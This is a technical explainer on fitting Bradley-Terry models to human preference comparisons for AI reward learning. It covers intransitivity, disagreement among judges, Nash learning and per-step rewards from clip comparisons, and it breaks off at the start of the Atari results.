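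The solution is to compute the score from features of the item. Statisticians did this long before neural networks: *Bradley-Terry Models in R* describes software in which each score is a weighted sum of known properties, so that only the weights need estimating. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network r, which takes in a prompt x and an answer y. Researchers train it to minimise

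loss = −Σ ln P(winner beats loser) = −Σ ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))))]

This loss is the same log-likelihood with a minus sign. If the network gives the winner a 30% chance of winning, training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a gradient of size 0.7 on each score. If it already gives the winner a 99% chance, the gradient's size is 0.01. Because one network scores all the answers, each comparison also changes the scores of similar answers.

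Sun and colleagues prove that this works in principle. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and that people are rarely close to unanimous. Under these assumptions, a well-trained network's predicted probabilities and reward differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. But the main term in their error bound shrinks like n^(−k/(k + d)), where d is the length of the embedding and k depends on how smooth the reward is and how rarely people are nearly unanimous. With k = 4 and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, a million times more data would reduce this term by less than 3%, so the theorem doesn't explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons.

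### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues also question whether a reward model needs to estimate probabilities. If a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, any reward that puts the answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency, leads to the same choice. They assume that labellers are more often right when two answers differ more in quality, and prove that a model that nearly always agrees with the labels will also nearly always agree with the true order. But their bound applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of labels, and no model can do that on new labels if people mislabel more than 15% of the pairs.

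The order of the scores is also not enough when an algorithm averages rewards, as in the earlier coin toss between A and C. Changing the scores of A, B and C from 2.20, 1.10 and 0 to 10, 1 and 0 keeps their order, but the coin toss goes from being worth the same as B to being worth five times as much.

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method for choosing among finished answers. They split each comparison into two training examples, an answer labelled "won" and an answer labelled "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward. In the three-answer example, A won 75% of its comparisons, B 45% and C 30%, so the rewards are 1.10, −0.20 and −0.85. The order is the same as before, but the gaps differ. The classifier doesn't take the opposing answer as an input, so an answer that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as an answer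 that lost to a poor one. This matters less if opponents are chosen at random.

The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs with three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each in an original and a fine-tuned version, and two datasets of helpful and harmless conversations. An existing reward model, with errors added, replaced the human labellers. To test each learned reward, the researchers generated 500 answers to each test prompt, picked the one with the highest learned reward, and measured how much the existing model's rating improved.

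- With 40,000 comparisons and error rates from 5% to 38%, the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers lost less performance as the errors increased.
- With between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons at a fixed level of noise, the classifiers did better throughout.
- Comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when answers to the same prompt were close in quality, and small when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst.

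The simulated errors followed the logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes, so the classifiers' advantage didn't come from a mismatch between the model and the noise. The result on different prompts is harder to apply to people, because a person may not be able to judge whether a recipe is a better answer than a piece of legal advice, while a program can easily rate both on one scale.

### What fitting recovers when the model is wrong

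All of this analysis assumes that true scores exist. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (ICML 2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar start from the data instead. For each pair of answers that were compared, they take the proportion of comparisons each answer wins, and ask when a single score per answer can reproduce all these proportions.

One sufficient condition is that the winners and losers come from two independent sources. Suppose that, for some prompt, a good chatbot supplies the winners and produces answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A bad chatbot supplies the losers and produces the same answers with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. A then beats B in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the draws, and B beats A in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, which gives odds of 2.5 to 1. The odds of B over C are also 2.5 to 1. The odds of A over C are 0.25 to 0.04,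 or 6.25 to 1, which is 2.5 × 2.5, so the cycle condition holds. The general formula for the score is

r(x, y) = ln [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing y as a winner and as a loser. The scores here are 0.92, 0 and −0.92. They measure how much more typical an answer is of the good chatbot than of the bad one, which may not be how much a person would value it.

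Conversely, if a dataset fits the Bradley–Terry model, some pair of independent sources would produce the same preference probabilities, but the actual winners and losers need not have come from such sources. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong for datasets where someone made each winner by editing the loser, because the two are then closely related.

Training returns scores even when none fit the true preference probabilities exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. This divergence is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise, so training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities by this weighted average. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multiclass Probability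 Estimates* describes work from 1998 that fitted separate scores by minimising the same weighted quantity.

Each pair is weighted by how often it appears, so the closest fit depends on which comparisons people collected, and the same preferences can produce different scores. In the earlier example, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 80%, which no scores fit exactly. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit predicts 70%, 70% and 85%. If people compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, it predicts 67%, 67% and 81%.

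Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They started with preferences that fit the model exactly, then moved some wins around loops of three items, which leaves every item's win total unchanged, as in the example with 9, 8 and 6 wins. The table shows how the errors changed as they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072.

| Data | Error in scores | Average error in predicted probabilities |
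|---|---|---|
| Fit the model | 0.24 to 0.10 | 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points |
| Break the model | 0.25 to 0.07 | 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points |

The learned scores approached the same target in both cases. But when the data violated the model's assumptions, the predictions remained quite inaccurate, and more comparisons can't remove the error caused by this mismatch.

### Margin and connectivity

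In Pukdee and colleagues' analysis, the amount of data needed depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the true difference between two scores. A pair with a larger margin is easier to order, since a moderate error in the estimated scores won't reverse the order. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons cover the score differences that matter when the reward model is used. It is low if two candidate reward functions can give nearly the same score differences for the pairs that people compared but very different ones for other pairs.

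For three items A, B and C with separate scores, connectivity is 3 if all pairs are compared equally often. It falls to 1.5 if half the comparisons are between A and B and half are between B and C. If 99% are between A and B and the rest are between B and C, connectivity is about 0.04, and C's position depends on very few judgments.

If the complexity of the network contributes the usual factor of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, the penalty term in the accuracy guarantee is proportional to 1/(√n × connectivity × margin²). Halving the connectivity then requires four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, and halving the margin requires sixteen times as many. These are worst-case figures, and real training may need far fewer comparisons.

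When two answers' scores are far apart, it is easy to learn which answer is better but hard to estimate the size of the gap. Win rates of 99% and 99.9% correspond to score gaps that differ by 2.3, yet telling them apart takes hundreds of comparisons. Sun and colleagues' bound on reward differences also worsens for pairs in which one answer nearly always wins, and they recommend comparing answers of similar quality when the aim is to learn the gaps.

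Pukdee and colleagues first checked their two factors in an artificial setting with 16 items. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, improved accuracy considerably when there were few comparisons, but helped less with more data. Connectivity peaked at about 4. It fell to 0.03 when the losers were almost all very bad answers and to 0.006 when they were almost all very good ones, and accuracy was poor in both cases. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and raising it helped only when the margins were already large.

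They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
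| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the first two datasets despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while the test covers general requests. But the experiment included only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. HH-RLHF also had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a similar margin, yet training on it gave slightly lower accuracy. Connectivity can at least be calculated before training a reward model, whereas the true margin depends on the unknown scores that the comparisons are used to estimate.

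## When does a single number misdescribe what people prefer?

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model always returns the scores that best fit the comparisons, but the scores alone don't show how good that fit is. They can mislead when preferences are circular, when judges disagree, and when judgments change over time.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose people compare three answers and pick A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and C over A 80% of the time. If they compare each pair ten times at these rates, each answer wins eight times against one opponent and twice against the other, for ten wins in total. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. An agent that uses these scores as rewards gets the same reward for each answer, although people have a clear preference in every pair.

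Most violations of the cycle condition are milder. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits preferences into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which they can't. In the earlier three-item example with probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.8, the log-odds are 1.10 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and −1.39 for C over A. They add up to 0.81, but would add up to zero if the cycle condition held. A third of this sum, 0.27, is the cyclic part of each. Subtracting it leaves 0.83, 0.83 and −1.66, which scores of 1.66, 0.83 and 0 reproduce.

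These preferences are still transitive. They would form a cycle only if the cyclic part were larger than 1.66, the gap between the best and worst answers. In the example with 80% for each pair, the linear part is zero and the cyclic part is 1.39. Singh and Davidov likewise note that data that fail their statistical test are likely, but not necessarily, intransitive.

### Do people have circular preferences?

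In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce circular preferences. He offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five, which ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. Tversky showed the chances as slices of a circle, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win, but the difference in chances between the first and last was obvious. Someone who chose by prize between neighbours and by chance between the first and last would prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first. Tversky presented each pair 20 times to eight students, chosen from 18 because they leaned towards this pattern in a first session, and most of them showed it.

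Later work weakened this result. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne applied a more suitable statistical test to Tversky's data and found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in only one of the eight students. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober repeated the experiment with 18 new people in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Nearly all of their choices fitted a model in which each person's ranking is always transitive but can change.

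Datasets for training chatbots rarely allow a test for cycles, because the test needs three answers that people have compared in every pairing, and a typical answer appears in only one comparison. Most recent measurements are of language models that judge answers in place of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of the testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

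These rates don't rule out a single score for each answer. Even the earlier probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.9, which fit the model exactly, produce circular results about 11% of the time. Evidence against a single score has to come from comparing the same answers repeatedly.

Some cycles also come from how judges read the options. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the choices of 20 language models and found fewer cycles in more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles on questions from Quora. Models that tended to choose an option by its position, first or second, were more likely to have cycles. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

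*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a language model's repeated choices much as Regenwetter and his colleagues explained cycles in people's choices. The choices may come from several consistent orderings that produce a cycle when pooled. The paper's statistical model recovers the separate orderings from the pooled choices. If this is the usual cause of cycles, a single number per item may describe each ordering correctly, and the mistake is fitting one set of numbers to all of them.

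### Models that score pairs

Statisticians have also built models that can represent cycles directly. In the blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed in 2016, each item has two positions in space, called its blade and its chest. An item has an advantage when its blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from its own. In the version that *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) calls the distance embedding, the log-odds of a over b are

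|blade of b − chest of a|² − |blade of a − chest of b|²

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) illustrates intransitivity with rock-paper-scissors. We give each move two points, a blade and a chest, and put its blade on the chest of the move it beats. If the three chests form a triangle with sides of 1.18, each move's log-odds of beating that move are 1.18², or 1.39, which is a probability of 80%.

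The drawback is that the model needs many parameters. Each item takes 2d numbers when positions have d dimensions, and *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes that the model performs well when d is large, roughly proportional to the number of items. With 100 items and d = 50, the model uses 10,000 numbers to describe 4,950 pairs. The likelihood can also have several peaks, so a search may stop at a lower one, which can't happen with Bradley–Terry.

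For chatbots, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, let a neural network compute a list of numbers for each answer. In the simplest case the list has two numbers, so answer i is an arrow on a flat surface, pointing to (a_i, b_i). The log-odds of i over j are

s(i over j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

A model can give each answer i two numbers, a_i and b_i, and set the log-odds that people prefer i to j to a_i b_j − a_j b_i. If b_i is 1 for every answer, this reduces to a_i − a_j, the Bradley–Terry formula. If the pairs of numbers for three answers are arrows of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next one round the circle, and a length of about 1.27 gives each win a probability of 80%. Giving each answer more pairs of numbers adds more terms of the same form, and with enough terms the formula can reproduce any table of pair probabilities strictly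 between 0 and 1.

The network reads each answer once and combines the resulting lists afterwards. Ranking 500 answers therefore takes 500 runs, as with an ordinary reward model. A network that reads two answers together would need 124,750 runs to compare every pair, and its output can depend on which answer comes first.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on artificial cycles. They took answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and labelled the pairs so that the preferences formed a cycle. Their model predicted all the labels correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models got between 50% and 63% right. No ranking of three answers can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so a model that gives each answer a single score could get at most 67% right.

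They also compared the models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model as the base, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. RewardBench has one good and one bad answer for each prompt, so its labels contain no cycles and the gain can't come from modeling them. It may come from the network's extra flexibility.

Training chatbots with the new model gave mixed results. A language model judged the chatbots' answers against those of GPT-4-turbo. In all 12 settings, chatbots trained with the new model beat GPT-4-turbo more often than those trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model. But their answers were also longer in all 12, and such judges tend to favour long answers. After a correction for length, the new model did worse than the Bradley–Terry model in 10 of the 12.

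### Nash learning from human feedback

A preference model that scores pairs doesn't supply a reward to maximise, so the agent needs a different goal. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The goal is the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

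max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′)

A policy that solves this is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by switching policies. An opponent can always copy π and win half the time, so the best guarantee is 50%, and some policy always achieves it. In the cycle with 80% for each pair, a policy that always answers A loses 80% of the time to one that always answers C, while a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins 50% against every opponent. Random choice also gives a best option to the agent described earlier, which had none because its three behaviours formed a cycle.

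Munos and colleagues use an example with three types of people to show how this differs from maximising a reward. Type 1 always prefers B to A, type 2 always prefers A to C, and type 3 always prefers C to B. Each type chooses at random within the other two pairs. If type 1 makes up 30% of the population and the other two make up 35% each, then 65% of choices favour B over A, 67.5% favour A over C and 67.5% favour C over B.

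The Bradley–Terry model gives A a slightly higher score than B or C, so an agent that maximises the reward always answers A. If type 1 were slightly more common than the other types instead of slightly less, the agent would always answer B. The Nash policy answers A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%, and a slight change in the population changes these figures only slightly.

Munos and colleagues propose the Nash-MD algorithm to find the equilibrium. At each step, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy. The algorithm makes answers that people would prefer to the opponent's more likely, in proportion to exp(η × P(answer beats opponent)), where η is the step size. Policies trained only against themselves can keep circling the equilibrium, but Nash-MD provably converges to it when the game penalizes straying from the starting policy.

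In a text-summarising experiment judged by a large language model, the best version of Nash-MD beat ordinary reward-based training 60% of the time. A version trained only to beat the starting policy won 15% of comparisons with the reward-trained system. Munos and colleagues warn that they did not tune the settings for each approach and that the two approaches used different learned models of preference, so the figures don't show that Nash learning is better.

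Nash learning has another advantage in principle. The scores that best fit intransitive preferences depend on which pairs people compared most often, whereas the probability that a person prefers A to B does not. But a preference model trained on limited data can still be inaccurate for pairs that rarely appear in that data. Training also requires an answer from the opponent for every answer the policy produces.

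### When judges disagree

Pooling can cause problems even without cycles. Suppose 60% of judges rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The pooled preferences then contain no cycle, and a majority prefers A to each of the others. If people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model still ranks B first.

| Comparison | Judges who agree | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
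| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

With ten comparisons per pair, A wins 12 times, B 14 times and C 4 times. B comes first because every judge prefers it to C. A would have come first if nobody had compared anything with C, or if people had compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this result is general. Hidden context is the paper's term for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the judge is, which instructions the judge received, and momentary errors of judgment. If people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the items by Borda count, which is each item's average probability of beating another item.

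The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. In our example with 100 voters, A gets 120 points, B 140 and C 40. The result holds because, as we saw, the fit makes each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An item's predicted wins rise with its score, so the item with more wins must have the higher score.

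Reward learning therefore inherits the known weaknesses of this voting rule, including an incentive to lie. If the 60% who like A best claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, A would win with 120 points, against 100 for C and 80 for B.

Whether the model is wrong to put B first depends on how strongly the judges feel. Suppose a judge's first choice is worth 2 to them, their second 1 and their last 0. Then A is worth 1.2 on average and B is worth 1.4, so B is the better answer for this group. But if the 60% who prefer A value it at 10 and all other values stay the same, A is worth 6 on average and is the better answer. The judges would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

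A hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college illustrates the danger. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Their comparisons train the chatbot to mention it less, which slightly improves the answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the scores rank items by their average value. The effect of the hidden context must be independent across items and have the same distribution for each, and small effects in either direction must be possible. Ordinary noise may meet this condition, but disagreement about the Pell Grant doesn't, because it makes opinions of one answer vary far more than opinions of another. When the Borda count gives little weight to strong feelings, that isn't always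 a fault, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as they note.

### A range of scores for each answer

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that output a probability distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

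where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model, except that the amount of noise can differ between items. In the other version, the model gives a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. That version can fit the example with 60% and 40% exactly. B always gets a 3 and C always gets a 2, while A gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. The wide spread of A's ratings indicates that people disagree about it.

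The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward models received no labels showing which criterion applied. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions in the table rank each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the average.

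| Labels and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, bell curve | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, bell curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, rating scale | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, rating scale, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

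Learning a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions ranked the harmful answer first more often than the single score did. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, which penalises answers that one group of raters liked and the other did not. This ranking still reduces each answer to a single number, so the distribution adds only a choice of which number to use.

The distributions can also show that hidden context exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution. For the bell-curve version, this share was 89% with helpfulness labels, 77% with harmlessness labels and 53% with both.

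*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) extends the rating-scale idea with labels that mark an answer as good, normal or bad. These labels tie the ratings to absolute quality, which comparisons alone can't do. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but the systems it compares differ in their base models and training data, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from using distributions.

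### How much can pooling cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly a system can do when it learns from people who disagree. They assume that each user values each answer between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter β controls how reliably they pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves.

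Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5, and 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group almost always picks A, while the second picks the other answer only 62% of the time because it values the two almost equally. A therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer. A is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but someone who sees one comparison from each user can't tell which answer has the highest average.

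In general, no method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This limit is about 2.5 at β = 5, and Nash learning achieves it. The worst case for the Borda count, and therefore for Bradley–Terry rewards, is between 2.5 and 6.4 at β = 5.

Those figures apply when training can move the policy anywhere. In practice, developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting far from its starting model, and then the worst-case distortion of Bradley–Terry rewards grows exponentially with β. Suppose most comparisons are between a very popular answer C and either A or B, but the starting model almost never produces C. The fit then depends mostly on the comparisons with C and may get the order of A and B wrong. Only the order of A and B matters, because the policy can't move far enough to produce C. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee. If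 developers don't choose the two answers in each pair independently, the distortion of Bradley–Terry rewards can be unlimited.

The same concern applies to public chatbot rankings, which fit one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks. Gölz and colleagues point out that one of these, Chatbot Arena, deliberately shows new and highly ranked systems more often, which may affect the rankings.

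These are all worst cases, and they don't measure how much real chatbots lose. Nash learning also isn't the better choice for every population, even though it has the better guarantee. In the example with 60% and 40%, a majority prefers A to each of the other two answers, so the Nash policy always produces A, even for the 40% who rank it last. Bradley–Terry rewards lead to B, which everyone ranks first or second. B also has the higher average value if each judge's first, second and third choices are evenly spaced in value.

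### When preferences change over time

Time is also hidden context if the training data don't include it. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time in January and 40% of the time in June. With the same number of comparisons from each month, the pooled rate is 60%, and A's fitted score is 0.41 higher than B's. The true difference was 1.39 in January and −0.41 in June, so the fitted difference is wrong for both months and ranks the two items in the wrong order for June.

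In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticize most models of human feedback in reinforcement learning for being static. People learn about an agent as they work with it, and their energy and motivation vary. Lindner and El-Assady call for models that adapt to these changes but offer no experiment to show how much the changes matter.

Statisticians already have Bradley–Terry models with changing scores for sports and games, where players improve and decline. Each item's score is a function of time, and the formula uses the two scores at the time of the comparison.

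Without further assumptions, every moment would need its own set of comparisons, so the models assume that scores change gradually. In a simple version, each score follows a random walk, taking a small random step each day, so a comparison from yesterday is more informative about today's score than one from last year.

*Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) uses covariance functions, which specify how closely an item's score at one time should resemble its score at another. For undated matches in the video game StarCraft, it uses a constant function, which keeps the scores fixed. If the function allows too little change, the model misses real shifts, and if it allows too much, the model treats chance results as shifts.

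The Elo system handles drift more simply. After each game, the winner gains points in proportion to how unlikely the win was, so recent results gradually outweigh old ones.

If preferences change for a recorded reason, a reward model can take that reason as an input and still output one number. It could score an answer differently for January and June, or for novices and experts. This is a good defence of single scores against both disagreement and change, but it only works if the data include the relevant context. People also often supply fresh comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did, and these can correct slow drift if the system gives less weight to old ones.

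Scores that drift over time still don't measure progress on an absolute scale. If A's lead over B shrinks between January and June, the comparisons can't show whether A got worse or B got better, because nobody compared A in June with A in January. The model links A's scores in those two months only by assuming that scores change gradually.

In an inter-temporal comparison, the two items are moments of the same episode, and one person judges both by the same standard. Time in a drifting model refers instead to when people made their judgments, and each judgment compares two items as they stand at that time.

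## How does a choice between two stretches of behaviour become a reward for each step?

A person who compares two clips of an agent gives one answer about dozens of steps, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for every step. The usual solution is to assume that a clip's Bradley–Terry score is its partial return, the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to its steps.

### Comparing two sums

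If R(σ) is the sum of the rewards r(s_t, a_t) over all the steps of segment σ, the model is

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(σ₁) − R(σ₂))))

Suppose a reward model gives the three steps of one clip rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the three steps of another clip rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0.4. The sums are 1.0 and 0.5, a difference of 0.5, so the model predicts a probability of about 0.62 that a person picks the first clip.

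Using a sum adds assumptions to those of the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes additivity, meaning that a clip's value is the total of its steps' separate values. It also gives all steps equal weight. Christiano and colleagues note that this treats the viewer as indifferent to when things happen, and that a discounted sum would also have been reasonable. The reward is also Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current step.

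Additive rewards can express a preference for steady behaviour over uneven behaviour. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm had to stay close to a target, and the instructions rated being near for part of the clip and far for the rest as worse than staying at an intermediate distance. If the reward is minus the distance, a clip with distances of 0 and 2 ties with a clip with distances of 1 and 1. If the reward is minus the squared distance, the totals are −4 and −2, so the steady clip scores higher, as intended. But no Markovian reward can reflect a viewer's dislike of repeated movements unless the state records the earlier movements.

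Adding rewards across steps also lets us infer their relative sizes from comparisons. When people compare single items, the size of the gap between two rewards shows only in how consistently they choose. But if someone reliably prefers a clip with one delivered cup and one wasted move to a clip with two useful moves, that preference shows that the delivery is worth more than two useful moves minus a wasted one.

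### How one answer changes every reward

As with chatbot answers, the loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the person's choice. If the person preferred σ₁, the effect on each step follows from two facts:

1. The slope of −ln P with respect to the difference R(σ₁) − R(σ₂) is −(1 − P).
2. Raising the reward of any step in σ₁ by a small amount raises the difference by the same amount. Raising the reward of any step in σ₂ lowers it by the same amount.

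The slope is therefore −(1 − P) for every step of the preferred clip and +(1 − P) for every step of the other. In the example, if the person picks the first clip, its three rewards rise and the other clip's three rewards fall, all in proportion to 0.38. Adjusting the rewards directly with a step size of 0.1 makes them about 0.24, 0.54 and 0.34 for the first clip and 0.06, −0.04 and 0.36 for the second. The predicted probability rises from 0.62 to 0.67. If the person had picked the second clip, the changes would have been in the opposite direction and larger, in proportion to 0.62. If the person had called the clips equally good, the first clip's rewards would have fallen and the second's risen in proportion to 0.12.

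A comparison pushes the reward of every step in a clip by the same amount, even if only one step impressed the viewer. Steps end up with different rewards because the same steps appear in different comparisons. Suppose one clip shows the cup robot moving from square 2 to 3 and on to 4, and another shows it moving from 2 to 3 and back to 2. The move from 2 to 3 is in both clips, so its two pushes cancel out. The viewer's choice changes only the rewards for going right and left from square 3. With a neural network, it also changes the rewards of similar steps.

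In long clips, small differences per step add up to confident predictions. A 90% preference requires a gap of 2.2 between the two sums of rewards, or an average of 0.09 per step when the clips have 25 steps. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the predictions when the clips are equally long, so researchers commonly rescale the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy.

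### From whole runs to short clips

Early systems learned from comparisons of whole runs. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, because people know what a swarm should do but can't say what reward a single robot should get. The agent shows an expert one complete run at a time, and the expert says whether it is better than the best run so far.

Akrour and colleagues' algorithm sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into groups, describes each run by the fraction of time it spends in each group, and learns a weight for each group. To score a run, it multiplies each fraction by its group's weight and adds the results. The score is therefore the average weight per step, so the weight of a step's group serves as the reward for that step. The algorithm fits the weights with a ranking method that looks for a clear margin between better and worse runs,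 rather than with the Bradley–Terry formula.

Akrour and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated problems, driving a car up a mountain and choosing drug doses over a year of cancer treatment. After about 15 comparisons, it did as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Fixed rules made the comparisons in place of an expert, and the largest policy had only 397 parameters. They remarked that an expert may like or dislike a run because of a few fragments of it, and suggested learning preferences about fragments in future work.

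In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked for choices between fragments of behaviour. Each question showed two short runs from the same starting state, which lasted 10 steps in most tasks and 300 steps, or a few seconds, in a bicycle simulator. The model assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the run that is closer to what that policy would do. It adds up each run's distance from the policy at every step and uses Thurstone's normal curve to turn the difference between the two totals into a probability. This model also compares two sums, but of distances instead of rewards. A program that knew the target policy gave the answers.

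Starting both clips from the same state ensures that neither begins closer to the goal, but it requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. A physical robot can rarely be reset this way.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues dropped the shared starting state and used neural networks to compute the rewards. Their robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and their Atari clips had 25 steps. They told the contractors to judge only what happened in a clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. For example, an agent with more lives left should get no credit for them. To keep the agent from inferring the goal without human help, they blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped telling the agent when an episode had ended, since an ending often means failure.

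The reward model was an average of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because viewers occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%. The change reduces the effect of mistakes on training. If a contractor mistakenly chooses a clip whose summed reward is 5 lower than the other's, the gradient on each reward in both clips has a size of 0.99 under the original formula, but only 0.11 with the allowance for random answers.

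On the eight simulated robot tasks, the 700 human comparisons per task were 50% to 100% as efficient as answers from a program that knew the true reward, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where people did clearly better than the program. The instructions for Ant asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn. Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually comes before success.

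The Atari results varied by game:

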